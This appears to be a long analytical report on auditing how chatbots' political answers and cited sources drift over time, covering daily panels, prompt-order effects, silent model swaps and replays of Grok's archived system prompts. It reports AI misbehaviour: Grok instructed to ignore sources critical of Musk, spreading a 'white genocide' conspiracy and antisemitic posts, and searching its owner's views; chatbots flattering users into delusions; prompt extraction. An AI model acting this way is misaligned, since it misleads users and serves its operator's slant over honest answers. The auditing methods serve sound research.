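The extra hedging could explain part of such a shift. Most studies of this kind place models left of centre, as Vasilyev notes. If a model starts there and becomes more cautious, its average score moves towards the middle, which means to the right, even if it favours the same side as before whenever it takes one. Here are three invented sets of 100 answers, in which a left-leaning answer counts as −1, a neutral one as 0 and a right-leaning one as +1:

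| | Left | Neutral | Right | Average | Left share of answers that lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 30 | 60 | 10 | −0.20 | 75% |
| Week 36, more cautious | 15 | 80 | 5 | −0.10 | 75% |
| Week 36, changed balance | 25 | 60 | 15 | −0.10 | 63% |

Both versions of week 36 have the same average, but only the one with the changed balance would usually count as a political shift. If *Changing Tunes* places hedged answers in the middle of its scale, the two trends Nogueira and colleagues report may be partly the same trend. Publishing the three counts alongside the average would show whether they are.

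The link with new releases needs a baseline too. If a company released something in 12 of the 36 weeks, a third of all shifts would fall in a release week by chance. Releases can also look like gradual drift when an auditor averages the models. Suppose three companies' models each shift right once, in weeks 8, 19 and 30 respectively. Their average moves right in three steps, which look like a steady trend once some noise is added. The auditor therefore has to inspect each model separately before averaging.

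Questions about regulation carry a further risk, because a model may reject most proposals for change, whichever side makes them. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave 66 models a questionnaire on Swiss policy and found the usual lean to the left. This lean largely disappeared when nine leading models voted on 48 real Swiss referenda. Two of the nine voted no on 83% to 94% of the proposals, at similar rates for progressive and conservative ones.

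A model whose answers increasingly favour the status quo will seem to move right if most of the panel's questions are about introducing environmental or labour rules, and left if most are about repealing them. Asking about each rule twice, once as a proposal to introduce it and once as a proposal to repeal it, would reveal this.

### Scoring stance, emphasis and hedging

The simplest way to score stance is to record which side's arguments appear in an answer. The Washington Post did this and reported that ChatGPT gave only left-leaning arguments 80% of the time. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, repeated the test and obtained similar results under the newspaper's instructions, which included a limit of 30 words. Then it removed the restrictions one by one. The first row below shows the newspaper's own figures and the others come from the repeat:

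| Answers with only left-leaning arguments | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The newspaper's instructions | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| No word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| No added instructions at all | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| No added instructions, no fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

The fringe questions included whether the United States should conquer new territory for resources, and "yes" is not the standard conservative answer to that. The word limit matters most for tracking change, because a short answer has less room for a second side. An operator who tells a model to be brief could raise the share of one-sided answers by many points without changing the model's politics. Anyone who reports a change in stance should also report the length of the answers.

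Counting the arguments on each side also ignores how much weight each side gets. In the LessWrong post, two newer models rescored GPT-5.5's answers for weight. 72.6% of the answers showed at least some preference for the left, although only 21.1% failed to present right-leaning arguments substantively. The two judges often disagreed about this, and one scored some answers as containing both sides when they mentioned conservative ideas but gave them little credence. An engine could therefore shift its emphasis substantially while still mentioning both sides in every answer.

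People can judge the overall political impression of an answer directly. Stanford's business school reports that the political scientists Westwood, Grimmer and Hall had more than 10,000 Americans rate the slant of answers from 24 models to 30 questions. For 18 of the questions, people perceived nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Such ratings are a good check on an automated score, but people's idea of the centre can also shift, so each round of rating needs to include some old answers.

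A word list like the one Vasilyev used for hedging is repeatable, but it counts "the law is contested" as hedging whether the model is expressing doubt or reporting a lawsuit. Also, if comments triple in length, as Mistral's did in September 2026, the share containing at least one listed word will probably rise even if the model is no less certain. Dividing the number of hedges by the word count helps. Vasilyev also had the chatbots rate their confidence in every score from 1 to 5, which provides a second measure.

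### The same actions judged twice a day

Vasilyev tested five configurations through ordinary chat windows, which don't let the user choose the exact model version or see the system prompt. They were Mistral's Vibe in Think mode, Google's Gemini Flash 3.6, Claude Sonnet 5, and Claude Opus 5 at two effort settings, which control how much the model reasons before it answers. From 13 September to 12 October 2026, each received two prompts twice a day in fresh temporary chats. One prompt listed 40 actions of the Obama, Trump and Biden administrations and asked for each action's net effect on the US population over 50 years. The other listed 15 hypothetical reforms, such as abolishing the electoral college, and asked for the size of each reform's effect on a scale from 1 to 5. This produced 16,500 judgments.

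Every configuration gave the actions of Obama and Biden positive average scores and those of both Trump administrations negative ones. Claude Opus 5 helped select the actions, and the prompt named the president responsible for each, so these averages are poor evidence of how the models would judge a neutral sample. Changes in the scores are more informative because the list stayed the same all month.

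To measure change, Vasilyev took a configuration's score v for action x on day t in run j, and compared it with the score for the same action d days later in run i:

D(d) = average of |v(x, t + d, i) − v(x, t, j)|

The average covers all actions, all pairs of days d days apart, and all four combinations of runs. For d = 0, it compares the two runs from the same day, which gives the noise floor. On the scale from −5 to +5, the noise floor was 0.27 to 0.39 points for Gemini and the three Claude configurations and 0.55 for Mistral. By d = 25, the average difference was 0.46 to 0.62 for the first four and about 1.0 for Mistral. Different chatbots asked on the same day mostly differed by 0.67 to 0.88 points. Except with Mistral, waiting 25 days therefore changed a judgment less than switching to another company's chatbot.

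D(d) does not show the direction of a shift because the formula discards plus and minus signs. It also understates small shifts. Suppose a chatbot always scores an action +2 or +3, and chooses +3 in 30% of draws in September and 50% in October, so its average rises by 0.2 points. Two September draws differ by 0.42 on average and two October draws by 0.50, so the mean noise is 0.46. A September draw and an October draw differ by 0.50 on average, which exceeds the noise by only 0.04. In this two-score case, the excess always equals the square of the shift.

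For the four configurations other than Mistral, the growth of 0.06 to 0.14 points from d = 1 to d = 25 is therefore more important than it looks. If their scores behaved as in the example, the typical action moved by about 0.24 to 0.37 points. Some actions may have moved up and others down. Averaging the draws for each date before subtracting, and keeping the signs, would show both the size and the direction of the movement.

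The timing of a temporary change also affects the curve. Only five pairs of days are 25 days apart, all starting between 13 and 17 September. Opus 5 behaved unusually on two of those starting days, so part of its apparent slow growth may come from that brief episode. Mistral's single step looked like drift because the share of day pairs that straddle 27 September rises with the gap between the days, from 3% at one day to 20% at five, 50% at ten and 100% at sixteen or more.

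### Why the order of the list matters

The two runs on each day listed the items in the same order, but the order changed from day to day. This reshuffling probably caused most of the 0.08 to 0.20 point jump between same-day and next-day scores. For most configurations, that jump was at least as large as the growth over the following 24 days.

The jump appeared in every configuration, and in most of them it depended little on how far an action had moved in the list. This suggests the scores changed because the prompt as a whole had changed, rather than because early or late items are scored differently.

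The order of questions in a prompt has spoiled a political audit before. AI Snake Oil's *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?* describes a 2023 paper that asked ChatGPT, in a single prompt, for its own views and those of the average Democrat and the average Republican. Colin Fraser found that when he reversed the order of the parties, ChatGPT's "opinions" agreed with the Republicans most of the time.

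Vasilyev's paired daily runs may also have missed variation within a day, because the second run immediately followed the first and both probably reached the same version of the service. On 28 September, Sonnet 5 gave two different dates for the end of its training data at different times of day, which suggests that the service could vary within hours. Comparisons between consecutive days would include that variation.

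Small changes to the schedule would separate these explanations without adding any runs. On half of the days, the auditor could use a different order for the second run than for the first. If same-day runs with different orders disagreed as much as runs from consecutive days, the order would explain the jump. The auditor could also delay the second run until evening on some days. Instead of using a new order every day, the auditor could rotate through ten fixed orders, so that days 1, 11 and 21 used identical prompts. Comparing those days would show change over time with no reordering.

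Giving each item its own chat would eliminate the problem, but with 55 items, five configurations and two runs, it would mean copying and pasting into 550 chats a day instead of 20. Without any of these changes, the best baseline for slow drift in Vasilyev's data is d = 1, because every comparison from d = 1 onward includes a reordering.

### Three changes behind the chat window

The evidence is clearest for Mistral's change. In its interface, the incognito mode became "Temporary chat" on 27 September, and the separate Think option disappeared a day later. According to its release notes, Mistral was moving accounts to a new version in phases from 14 September. The old Think mode used the company's Magistral reasoning models, but Mistral doesn't state which model runs the new one.

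The average absolute score for presidential actions fell from 3.20 to 2.50. The chatbot also became more consistent, with two runs on the same day differing by 0.66 points before the change and 0.46 after it. The overall noise floor of 0.55 averages the two periods, so it is too low for the first and too high for the second. For five of the eight quantities Vasilyev compared, including comment length and confidence, the daily values from before and after the change did not overlap. Because Mistral moved accounts in phases, a panel with several accounts might have recorded the change on different dates. News affects all accounts at once, so staggered dates would have been evidence of the migration even without release notes.

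Sonnet 5's interface showed no change. But every day Vasilyev asked the Claude models when their training data ended, and on six days between 18 and 24 September Sonnet answered August 2026 instead of January 2026. On those days its comments were 16% longer (82.5 characters on average instead of 71.0). It rated the reforms as having smaller effects (3.41 instead of 3.67) and as less contested among experts (3.49 instead of 3.78, on a scale from 1 to 5). Its scores for presidential actions hardly changed.

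A model's statement about its own training is unreliable, but here it changed along with the model's writing. Vasilyev compared the six days with all 475,020 possible choices of six days from the 29 usable ones. Fewer than one choice in 10,000 gave as large a difference in comment length. This test assumes that the days are interchangeable, but neighbouring days may resemble each other for unrelated reasons. Sliding the same pattern of days along the calendar would account for that, but it allows only about 30 positions, so the smallest possible p-value is around 0.03. The results from 22 September, in the middle of the episode, are more persuasive. Sonnet answered January again that day, and both comment length and contestedness returned to normal. Both departed from normal again the next day. Anthropic probably served a different model or configuration under the same name.

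Opus 5 named the same training date throughout, so its answers gave no such clue. On 15, 16, 18, 19 and 21 September, its scores moved towards zero for all four administrations. At the high effort setting, 8% of its scores on those days were exactly zero, compared with 1% or less on other days. At the maximum setting, 14% were. The average sizes of the two settings' scores rose and fell together over the month, with a correlation of 0.93, although the scores came from separate chats. A shared cause is therefore much more likely than chance or a fault in one setting.

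Vasilyev chose these five days after looking at the data, so almost any test on them would look impressive. To avoid this, Vasilyev compared all nine days before the release of Opus 5.5 with all days from its release on 22 September onward. Although the earlier group included four ordinary days, which would tend to shrink any difference, 11 of 12 quantities differed at the 5% level. That makes the change convincing, but its cause is unknown. Anthropic has published only one version of the system prompt for Opus 5, from July.

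A weekly panel could easily have missed the Opus episode, which was absent on Thursday 17 and Sunday 20 September. An auditor who asked every Thursday or every Sunday would have seen nothing, and one who asked every Wednesday would have seen one strange week without being able to tell how long the episode lasted. *Changing Tunes* covers a far longer period, which is necessary for detecting a slow shift, but weekly sampling can't resolve episodes of a few days. Running a small part of a weekly panel every day would cover both slow shifts and short episodes.

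### A reversal under one model name

In Vasilyev's data, the strength of judgments changed more than their direction. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, found a much larger change in the API version of ChatGPT-5. They studied how chatbots respond when a user slides into conspiracy theories or delusions. Another model, Kimi K2, played a trusting user in 20-turn conversations. One began with suspicions about vaccine contracts, another with the claim that a research station was controlling the weather. Graders recorded positive behaviours, such as pushback and referrals to outside help, and negative ones, such as flattery and treating a delusion as true, rating the strength of each from 1 to 3.

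The researchers ran their API tests in early October 2025 and compared the results with those from mid-August on the same 14 opening prompts. The August results came from SpiralBench, an existing benchmark whose creator co-wrote the paper. In August, ChatGPT-5 showed roughly ten times as much negative as positive behaviour. By October, the ratio had reversed. A change in the simulated user or the grading probably doesn't explain this, because it should have affected ChatGPT-4o too, and that model stayed about level.

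The direction of the reversal is more certain than its size. A fixed version of GPT-5 graded both sets of conversations, and the October ratio based on its grades was again about ten to one. The human graders, who scored only the October conversations, recorded average strengths of 5.05 for positive behaviour and 1.95 for negative, a ratio of 2.6. They also disagreed about some behaviours, with a correlation between two people's grades of 0.68 for referrals to help but only 0.22 for pushback, the behaviour closest to political framing.

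Both tests used the name "gpt-5-chat-latest". OpenAI documents this name as pointing to the version currently used in ChatGPT, so the model behind it can change. OpenAI most likely pointed it to a newer version between August and October. A researcher who cited the August result for "gpt-5-chat-latest" in October would have described nearly the opposite of how the model then behaved.

Kirgis and colleagues also compared the API with the chat window, where research assistants copied every message by hand. For ChatGPT-4o, negative behaviour averaged 12.70 through the API and 7.40 in the chat window. For ChatGPT-5, the difference was smaller and in the opposite direction, with averages of 1.95 through the API and 2.26 in the chat window. An auditor therefore can't convert API results into what users see with a single correction. An auditor who moved a ChatGPT-4o panel from the API to the chat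 window halfway through a year would have recorded a 42% fall that no user experienced.

### What a left-right score misses

The Opus episode shows how a loss of confidence can look like a political shift. Over the whole month and all five configurations, the Democratic presidents' actions scored about 4.3 points higher than Trump's. An auditor might track this gap as a measure of lean. During the episode, the average size of Opus's scores at high effort fell from 2.80 to 2.04. If every score had shrunk in that proportion, a 4.3-point gap would have narrowed to about 3.1. The auditor would then have reported a sharp move to the right, and then a move back to the left on 22 September, even though Opus had only given less extreme scores to all the presidents during the episode.

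In Sonnet's episode, by contrast, a left-right measure would have shown nothing, because the scores for presidential actions barely moved. But Sonnet's answers about reforms presented them as less important and less disputed among experts than before, a change in framing that favored neither party.

Averages across topics can hide political changes too. *Large Language Models are often politically extreme, usually ideologically inconsistent, and persuasive* compares 31 models with legislators, judges and voters, and concludes that the models' small overall lean comes from extreme views on different topics that cancel out. A model could move left on immigration and right on taxes while its average stayed the same. Kaplan (2026) reports a similar effect in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. Training small models on harmful advice clearly shifted their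 self-interest and acceptance of human oversight, but did not move a combined score over seven traits.

The remedy is to report each topic separately, but this takes more questions. The panel in *Changing Tunes* has about 17 questions per topic, so a topic's average is roughly 3.5 times as noisy as the average of all 200 questions. Twelve topics and three companies also give at least 36 series to inspect, and a few will show a trend by chance. An auditor can use half of the period to find the topics that seem to move and the other half to check whether they do.

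A single score on a political scale also leaves out what a model declines to say. *POW* (Azzopardi and Moshfeghi, 2025) proposes mapping the range of views that a model will endorse, stay neutral on or refuse. Refusals can also depend on who is asking. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) reports that Grok 3 took a position in at most 8% of its answers to the first question and the first push for an opinion. When pushed again, it took positions mainly with liberal users. A score based only on answers that take a position would change if the model started answering different people.

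Vasilyev's data can't show a change in refusals, because whenever a chatbot refused to score the list or broke the format, Vasilyev started a new chat and kept only the successful run. Logging the failed attempts would have taken little extra work. AI Watchman, by Dai and colleagues, tracks refusals but not the stance of the answers, which Vasilyev does record.

Temporary chats prevent earlier conversations from affecting the scores, but they can't show how answers change when a chatbot remembers the user. Metaxa and Engler (2026), in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, point out that most large chatbots now remember details about their users. According to *Framing the Narrative* (2026), Törnberg and Schimmel found that scores on political audits shift when the user states a different identity and the questions stay the same. If a company made its chatbot adapt more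 closely to each user's politics, scores from anonymous chats could stay flat while conservatives and liberals received increasingly different answers. Detecting this would require a few accounts with fixed, invented histories.

The reasoning setting can hide a change as well. When one of Kaplan's models answered without reasoning first, its answers shifted steadily as the harmful share of its training advice grew, but with reasoning on they looked unchanged even when three quarters of that advice was harmful. Four of Vasilyev's five configurations used a Think mode or a high effort setting, so they provide little evidence about the answers people get from a faster setting.

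### When events should change the answer

Some changes in a political panel's scores are legitimate. Vasilyev's prompt told the chatbots to count consequences that became apparent later, and the list of actions included tariffs that had already been struck down and reimposed in 2026. If another court ruling had come in late September, a chatbot with web search should have changed its score for the tariffs but not for the 2009 stimulus. Old actions can therefore serve as controls for recent ones. Opus 5 became more neutral about all four administrations at once, which rules out almost any single news event as the cause.

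Hypothetical reforms also serve as a control because they can't have new consequences. After the first day, their scores drifted less than those of the real actions, or not at all. This suggests that news contributed to the slow growth for real actions, but the evidence is weak because the reform scale runs only from 1 to 5 and leaves less room for movement.

Changes in answers to the *Changing Tunes* questions are harder to interpret, because the questions come from regulations that were themselves changing. Suppose a model's answer in January is that a proposed tariff will probably raise prices, and its answer in August, once the tariff is in force, is that prices have risen less than economists expected. The answer has moved to the right, but the change is justified if the new price data support it. For each large shift, the auditor has to check whether the evidence cited in the answer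 is new. If the answer relies on the same facts but weighs them differently, events probably don't explain the shift.

The timing of a change rarely shows what caused it. GPT-5's refusals on abortion rose during the Texas debate, but the rise was gone a week later, according to Metaxa and Engler. They suggest that such changes may reflect company policy but can't prove it. Anthropic says it wants "political even-handedness", and OpenAI says ChatGPT should have no political bias in any direction. A developer may therefore have intended a model's shift from the left towards the centre, though the shift wouldn't necessarily make the answers more accurate.

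The political scale can shift while a model's answers stay the same. The LessWrong post gives the example of birthright citizenship, which it says most conservatives supported until recently. A model whose answers have supported it in the same words for years will appear to have moved left if the auditor scores them by the parties' current positions. The auditor therefore has to freeze the scoring key along with the judge, and keep a judge with newer knowledge from updating the key unnoticed. Scoring the same saved answers with both the old and the current party positions would show how much of a trend comes from changes in those positions.

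## Grok in 2025: tracing a change by restoring old instructions

When a company publishes its old system prompts, an auditor can test directly whether new instructions changed the answers. In this method, called a replay, the auditor runs the same questions again with one archived component restored and the rest held fixed. The New York Times used it in September 2025 to test Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. Many people use Grok by tagging @grok in a post on X, Musk's social network.

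New York Times reporters tested Grok with 41 political questions from NORC, a survey research organization at the University of Chicago, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. They asked the questions through Grok's API, repeating them with system prompts that xAI had used on different dates. With the prompt of 11 July 2025, more than half of the answers were further to the right than before, especially on government and the economy. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) quotes the Times as reporting that about a third had moved left, mostly on social issues such as abortion. A business version of Grok, which did not use the public prompt, gave much more neutral answers, similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini.

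### Three incidents and a public archive

xAI began publishing Grok's prompts after a scandal, its second that year. In February 2025, users asked Grok who spread the most misinformation on X and looked at the reasoning it displayed. They found an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". An xAI engineer blamed an employee who had previously worked at OpenAI and had thought the change would help, as Czopek (2025) recounts in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*.

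In May, Grok started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball, animals or taxes. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, in a statement quoted in Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI says unauthorized modification made Grok spout white genocide conspiracy*. The company promised to post its prompts on GitHub so that the public could comment on every change. It also promised stricter internal review because the unauthorized change had bypassed the existing process, as Engadget reported in *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

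The Times could therefore restore prompts from mid-May onwards. The table combines The Decoder's account with heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk’s recent "corrections"* and Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt* (2025), which describes the wording of the May and July prompts.

| 2025 | Instructions | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| 16 May | Don't automatically defer to mainstream authority or media | Replay: Grok can't say whether left or right has been more violent since 2016 "without neutral statistics" |
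| 6 July | Assume that viewpoints from the media are biased; don't avoid substantiated claims that are "politically incorrect" | Replay: the left "has been associated with more violent incidents" |
| 8 July | Outdated instructions return for 16 hours | Public posts: praise of Hitler |
| After the posts | xAI temporarily withdraws the July changes | Replay: answers move clearly left |
| 11 July | Be more independent; don't "blindly trust" mainstream media | Replay: there are two genders (the 8 July answer was "potentially infinite") |

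On 15 July xAI went back to an earlier prompt that again allowed politically incorrect answers.

The swing to the left after 8 July strengthens the case considerably. Comparing two prompts gives an auditor only one difference, which might be a fluke. Here the answers moved right, then left, then right again as xAI changed the instructions back and forth, and that sequence is unlikely to have happened by chance.

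### What the comparison isolates

Public answers alone can't show why a chatbot's answer differs from an earlier one. WBUR's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) describes a user who asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilization. Grok answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk promised to "fix that by morning", and the new answer was "low fertility rates", a concern he often raises. xAI might have edited the system prompt or changed the model, or Grok might already have been giving the second answer some of the time.

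A replay removes most of this ambiguity. If the auditor changes only the prompt and keeps the model, questions and settings the same, any difference larger than chance comes from the prompt. So the auditor doesn't need the control questions that Cen and colleagues used to narrow down the causes of their unexplained steps.

However, the effect of a prompt can depend on which model receives it. In this invented example, the numbers are the share of answers that favour the right:

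| | May prompt | July prompt |
|---|---|---|
| May model | 30% | 40% |
| July model | 35% | 60% |

The public would have seen a rise from 30% to 60%. An auditor who replayed both prompts on the July model would measure a 25-point effect and might credit the prompt with nearly all of the change. The same replay on the May model would show a 10-point effect. The prompt's share has no single correct figure because the July model follows the new instructions more readily.

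The Decoder concludes that the public version's slant came from deliberate editorial choices, because the business version was neutral. The comparison is good evidence that the prompt produced much of the slant, but weaker evidence that the slant was intended. Nobody at xAI is known to have wanted the answers on abortion and discrimination to move left, and heise online reports that the gap between subject areas grew.

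### Was it the Grok that the public used?

xAI replaced Grok 3 with Grok 4 on 9 July, in the middle of the sequence. If the Times ran every prompt on one model, then for anyone who switched that day, either the 6 July or the 11 July prompt ran on a model they had not been using with it.

Many people didn't switch from Grok 3 to Grok 4, so the public was using two models at once. *Don't Change My View* (2025), a study of how to audit models for ideological bias, reproduces a Grok 4 system prompt that lists Grok 3 as free and Grok 4 as available only to paying subscribers. The Decoder, heise online and FlowingData don't give the model version in their accounts of the Times results. Each prompt could probably have been run on both models, since xAI still offered Grok 3 through its API in February 2026, when *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* collected answers from it.

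The Future of Life Institute found separate public prompt files for Grok 4, Grok 3, the bot on X and a feature that explains posts. Their instructions could conflict. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that on 11 July, Grok 4's prompt permitted politically incorrect statements if they were well supported, although xAI had removed similar permissions from Grok 3 after the antisemitic posts. An auditor who restores a Grok prompt from that date therefore has to state which of the files it came from.

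The same repository contained prefix prompts, which xAI inserts before a developer's own text when it serves Grok through the API. If such a prefix was active during the Times tests, the business version still had some instructions, and every restored prompt ran with a few lines that weren't there for its original users. A constant prefix would do little to distort a comparison between two dates, but it would matter more for the claim that Grok without its prompt is about as neutral as ChatGPT.

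One example gives some reason to doubt that restoring an old prompt reproduces the public bot's answers. With the 16 May prompt restored, Grok declined to say which side had been more violent. But in June the public bot had told a user that violence from right-wing Americans "tends to be more deadly", and Musk complained that this answer was "parroting legacy media". The user may have worded the question differently, xAI may have edited the prompt in between, or the bot may have found statistics through a search. The replay might also have produced the June answer if the question had been asked again.

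Because @grok answers in public, an auditor can check for such mismatches. A few hundred of its replies from one week would be enough. The auditor would send the same posts to the API with that week's prompt and count how often the new answer takes the same position as the original. If the answers rarely agree, the replay is missing something that affected the originals. The auditor would need copies of the replies made at the time, since the antisemitic posts from July survive mainly as screenshots.

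### Search results and survey questions

Grok 4 sometimes looked up its owner's opinions. When Willison asked it to say in one word whom it supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, it searched X for Musk's posts on the subject and cited his stance in its reasoning. Its prompt contained no instruction to do this. According to xAI, the model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion of its own, so it looked for what xAI or Musk had said.

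None of the three accounts mentions whether the Times ran its tests with search on. If search was off, this behaviour could not have appeared. If it was on, a replay in September would have retrieved September's web, including Musk's newer posts and two months of coverage of Grok. In a statement quoted by Willison, xAI said that people who asked Grok 4 for its surname sometimes got "MechaHitler", because the model had no surname, searched the web and found a meme about its own earlier posts. A May prompt that was harmless in May could therefore produce the "MechaHitler" reply in September. Replaying the prompt with stored search results would prevent this.

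The wording of a question affected whether Grok searched for Musk's posts. It did so when asked "who do you support", but "who should one support" produced a longer answer with arguments for both sides. Opinion surveys tend to ask what the respondent thinks, so they are more likely to trigger this search than questions from someone looking for information.

Survey questions also usually require the respondent to pick from a few options. The Grok 4 prompt in *Don't Change My View* let the model ignore a user's required format for a subjective political question and give a "truth-seeking, non-partisan" view instead. If one prompt in a replay contains such a line and another doesn't, the first will produce more answers that match none of the options. How those answers are scored could then shift the results by itself, as the scoring of refusals did in NewsGuard's audits.

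### How many draws?

The reported tally is weaker evidence than it looks. "More than half" and "about a third" would fit 21 of the 41 answers moving right, 14 moving left and six not moving. If each of the 35 answers that moved had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about 31% of the time. The division by subject is more convincing, because chance alone is unlikely to move economic answers one way and social answers the other.

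A change in the answers to any one question is easier to trust if the question was asked many times with each version of the instructions. heise online writes that the Times asked the questions "repeatedly", which could mean several times with each version or only once with each of several versions. WBUR puts the total at thousands of answers. With about six versions, asking each question once would give only 246 answers, so a total of 2,000 would mean about eight answers per question with each version, unless the total includes posts collected from X.

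Eight draws per question are enough to measure the panel as a whole but not single questions. If Grok leans right in 40% of its answers to a question, the difference between two sets of eight draws has a standard error of about 24 percentage points. For the average over 41 such questions, the standard error is about 4 points. A monitor with this design could therefore detect a modest shift in the average with some confidence, but would often be wrong about which questions had moved.

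More draws would also have allowed a test of each instruction's effect. The July update added at least two instructions, one about biased media and one about political incorrectness, and replaying the whole prompt doesn't show which of them changed the answers. An auditor could try the prompt with both lines, with neither and with each alone. With 20 draws per question, that makes 3,280 answers, which would cost about $100 even at ten times what Cen and colleagues paid per answer.

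### The missing instructions

xAI ran this kind of test itself after the antisemitic posts. Its explanation, which Willison (2025) reproduces, describes "multiple ablations", experiments that remove parts of the instructions to see which ones matter. It identified three. The first told the bot not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct", the second to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and the third to reply like a human and keep things engaging. Together they led the bot to copy hateful language from earlier posts in a thread.

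Only the line about offending people is missing from the public history, so outsiders could not have found it by replaying the published prompts. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, attributes such gaps to xAI updating the repository by hand, and recommends publishing each prompt automatically when it goes into service. xAI's apology, quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), blamed "an update to a code path upstream" of the bot, meaning that software outside the published files had put old text back into the prompt.

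An auditor could now test the three quoted lines by pasting them into a July prompt, but would need to replay whole conversations from X. The 41 survey questions would be a poor test because the lines did their damage by making the bot imitate other people's posts, and a survey question includes no posts to imitate.

The February and 14 May instructions are unavailable because xAI used them before it began publishing its instructions. Outsiders can therefore use the official archive to test the changes xAI made openly, but not the instructions behind any of the three scandals.

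Dates in such an archive also need checking. Lucas Hansen of CivAI, a nonprofit that explains AI risks, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that xAI had changed the prompt on Monday 7 July. The Verge's *xAI updated Grok to be more ‘politically incorrect’* dates the new lines to 7:01 p.m. Eastern time on Sunday. A day's difference matters little in a three-month study, but it matters when matching a prompt to particular posts. When files are updated manually, the bot may also have started using a prompt before or after it appeared on GitHub.

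Asking the chatbot for its instructions can reveal gaps, as it did in February, but the answer may be wrong. In July 2025 a user reported that Grok 4 Heavy, the most expensive version, would not show its prompt. Willison first took this for a deliberate restriction, then noted that it might be a display bug. When another user extracted a prompt, Willison said the model might have found ordinary Grok 4's prompt by searching the web.

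### Who still publishes prompts

xAI appears to have stopped. In late September 2026, xAI's GitHub account showed no update to the prompt repository since 18 November 2025, although the company had updated other projects there that month. It had released Grok 4.3 by July 2026. Either that model was running on instructions at least eight months old, or xAI no longer posted the current ones. A replay of Grok's changes during 2026 would have to rely on whatever prompts users managed to extract.

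Anthropic still publishes dated prompts for Claude's website and mobile apps, along with earlier versions. Willison notes, for example, that Claude Haiku 4.5 has one prompt from 15 October 2025 and another from 18 January 2026, so an auditor could run both on the same named model. The auditor would still lack the unpublished instructions for search and memory, and would also have to decide what date to give the model. The prompt for Claude Fable 5.1 contains a slot for the current date and time, and an auditor who restores an old prompt but fills in today's date has changed two things.

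Willison keeps an outside copy of these prompts, and a program checks them for changes once a day. The older entries come from Anthropic's own pages and carry Anthropic's dates. The collection began a few months before September 2026, and it is an independent record of what the company posted only from that point on.

Companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind published no system prompts as of November 2025, and the EU's code of practice for AI doesn't require them to. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter agree to include the system prompt in a report on each model, but that report goes to the EU's AI Office, so it doesn't give outsiders a prompt they can replay.

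### Changes that a prompt can't restore

On 21 June 2025, Musk asked X users for "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" statements to use in training Grok. The replies included claims that second-hand smoke is harmless and that COVID-19 vaccines had killed millions. If xAI had trained a model on these replies, a restored May prompt would have run on the retrained model. Answers under every prompt in the replay would have shifted by about the same amount, so comparing the prompts would not have revealed the change. Whether a replay finds no effect or a large one, it can't rule out that the operator also changed the answers by retraining the model.

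xAI's handling of the searches for Musk's views involved both kinds of change. It added a line on 15 July telling Grok 4 to answer from "independent analysis" rather than from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. A comment in the prompt had already announced that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works". An auditor who later removed the line and saw no more searches for Musk could conclude that it had never been necessary, when in fact the new model had made it redundant.

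An auditor needs the old model as well as the old prompt to detect retraining. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* put the same conversations about abortion to Grok 3 in February 2026 and to Grok 4.3 in July. The newer model was more willing to take a position with conservative users, and the positions differed considerably. The comparison shows what changed with the new release, but as the study notes, outsiders can't observe whether xAI intended the change or whether it was a side effect of other training decisions.

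## Tracking which sources are cited

Cited sources are easier to compare over time than framing, and companies that want answer engines to cite their sites will pay for tracking. Most published figures on how fast cited sources change therefore come from firms that sell it.

### Turnover reported by companies that sell tracking

The largest of these counts is SISTRIX's *AI Citation drift*. SISTRIX captured answers to 82,619 prompts in six countries once a week for 17 weeks, from 17 December 2025 to 8 April 2026. It calculated what share of each week's cited domains (whole websites, such as bbc.co.uk) had not appeared the week before. The average was 5% for Google's AI Overviews and 56% for Google's AI Mode. For ChatGPT, it was 74% in Germany, 60% in the United Kingdom and 42% in France.

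Ahrefs, which sells a similar service, looked at AI Overviews more often. Linehan's *AI Overviews Change Every 2 Days (But Never Change Their Mind)* covers more than 43,000 search keywords, each captured at least 16 times in a month. From one capture to the next, 45.5% of the cited web addresses were new, and the content changed 70% of the time. The meaning seemed much steadier, with an average cosine similarity of 0.95 out of 1 between consecutive texts. Linehan concludes that AI Overviews keep rephrasing a stable consensus.

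The score doesn't fully support that conclusion. A long answer about fluoride that lost its one sentence on tooth decay would probably still score close to 1. The "2 days" in the title is also doubtful. Ahrefs found that the content of an AI Overview lasted 2.15 days on average, but 16 captures in a month are about two days apart, so the figure may mostly reflect how often Ahrefs checked. In Linehan's own example, two AI Overviews about renters insurance differed after two minutes.

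Two other vendors got very different figures by counting differently. Profound's *AI Search Volatility* compares the domains cited on 11–13 June 2025 with those cited on 11–13 July, for about 80,000 prompts per engine. BrightEdge's *AI Search Citations* gives the percentage of domains whose citation share changed at all during one week in February 2026.

| | Comparison | Turnover |
|---|---|---|
| SISTRIX | Domains, one week apart | AI Overviews 5%, AI Mode 56%, ChatGPT 74% |
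| Linehan | Web addresses, consecutive captures | AI Overviews 45.5% |
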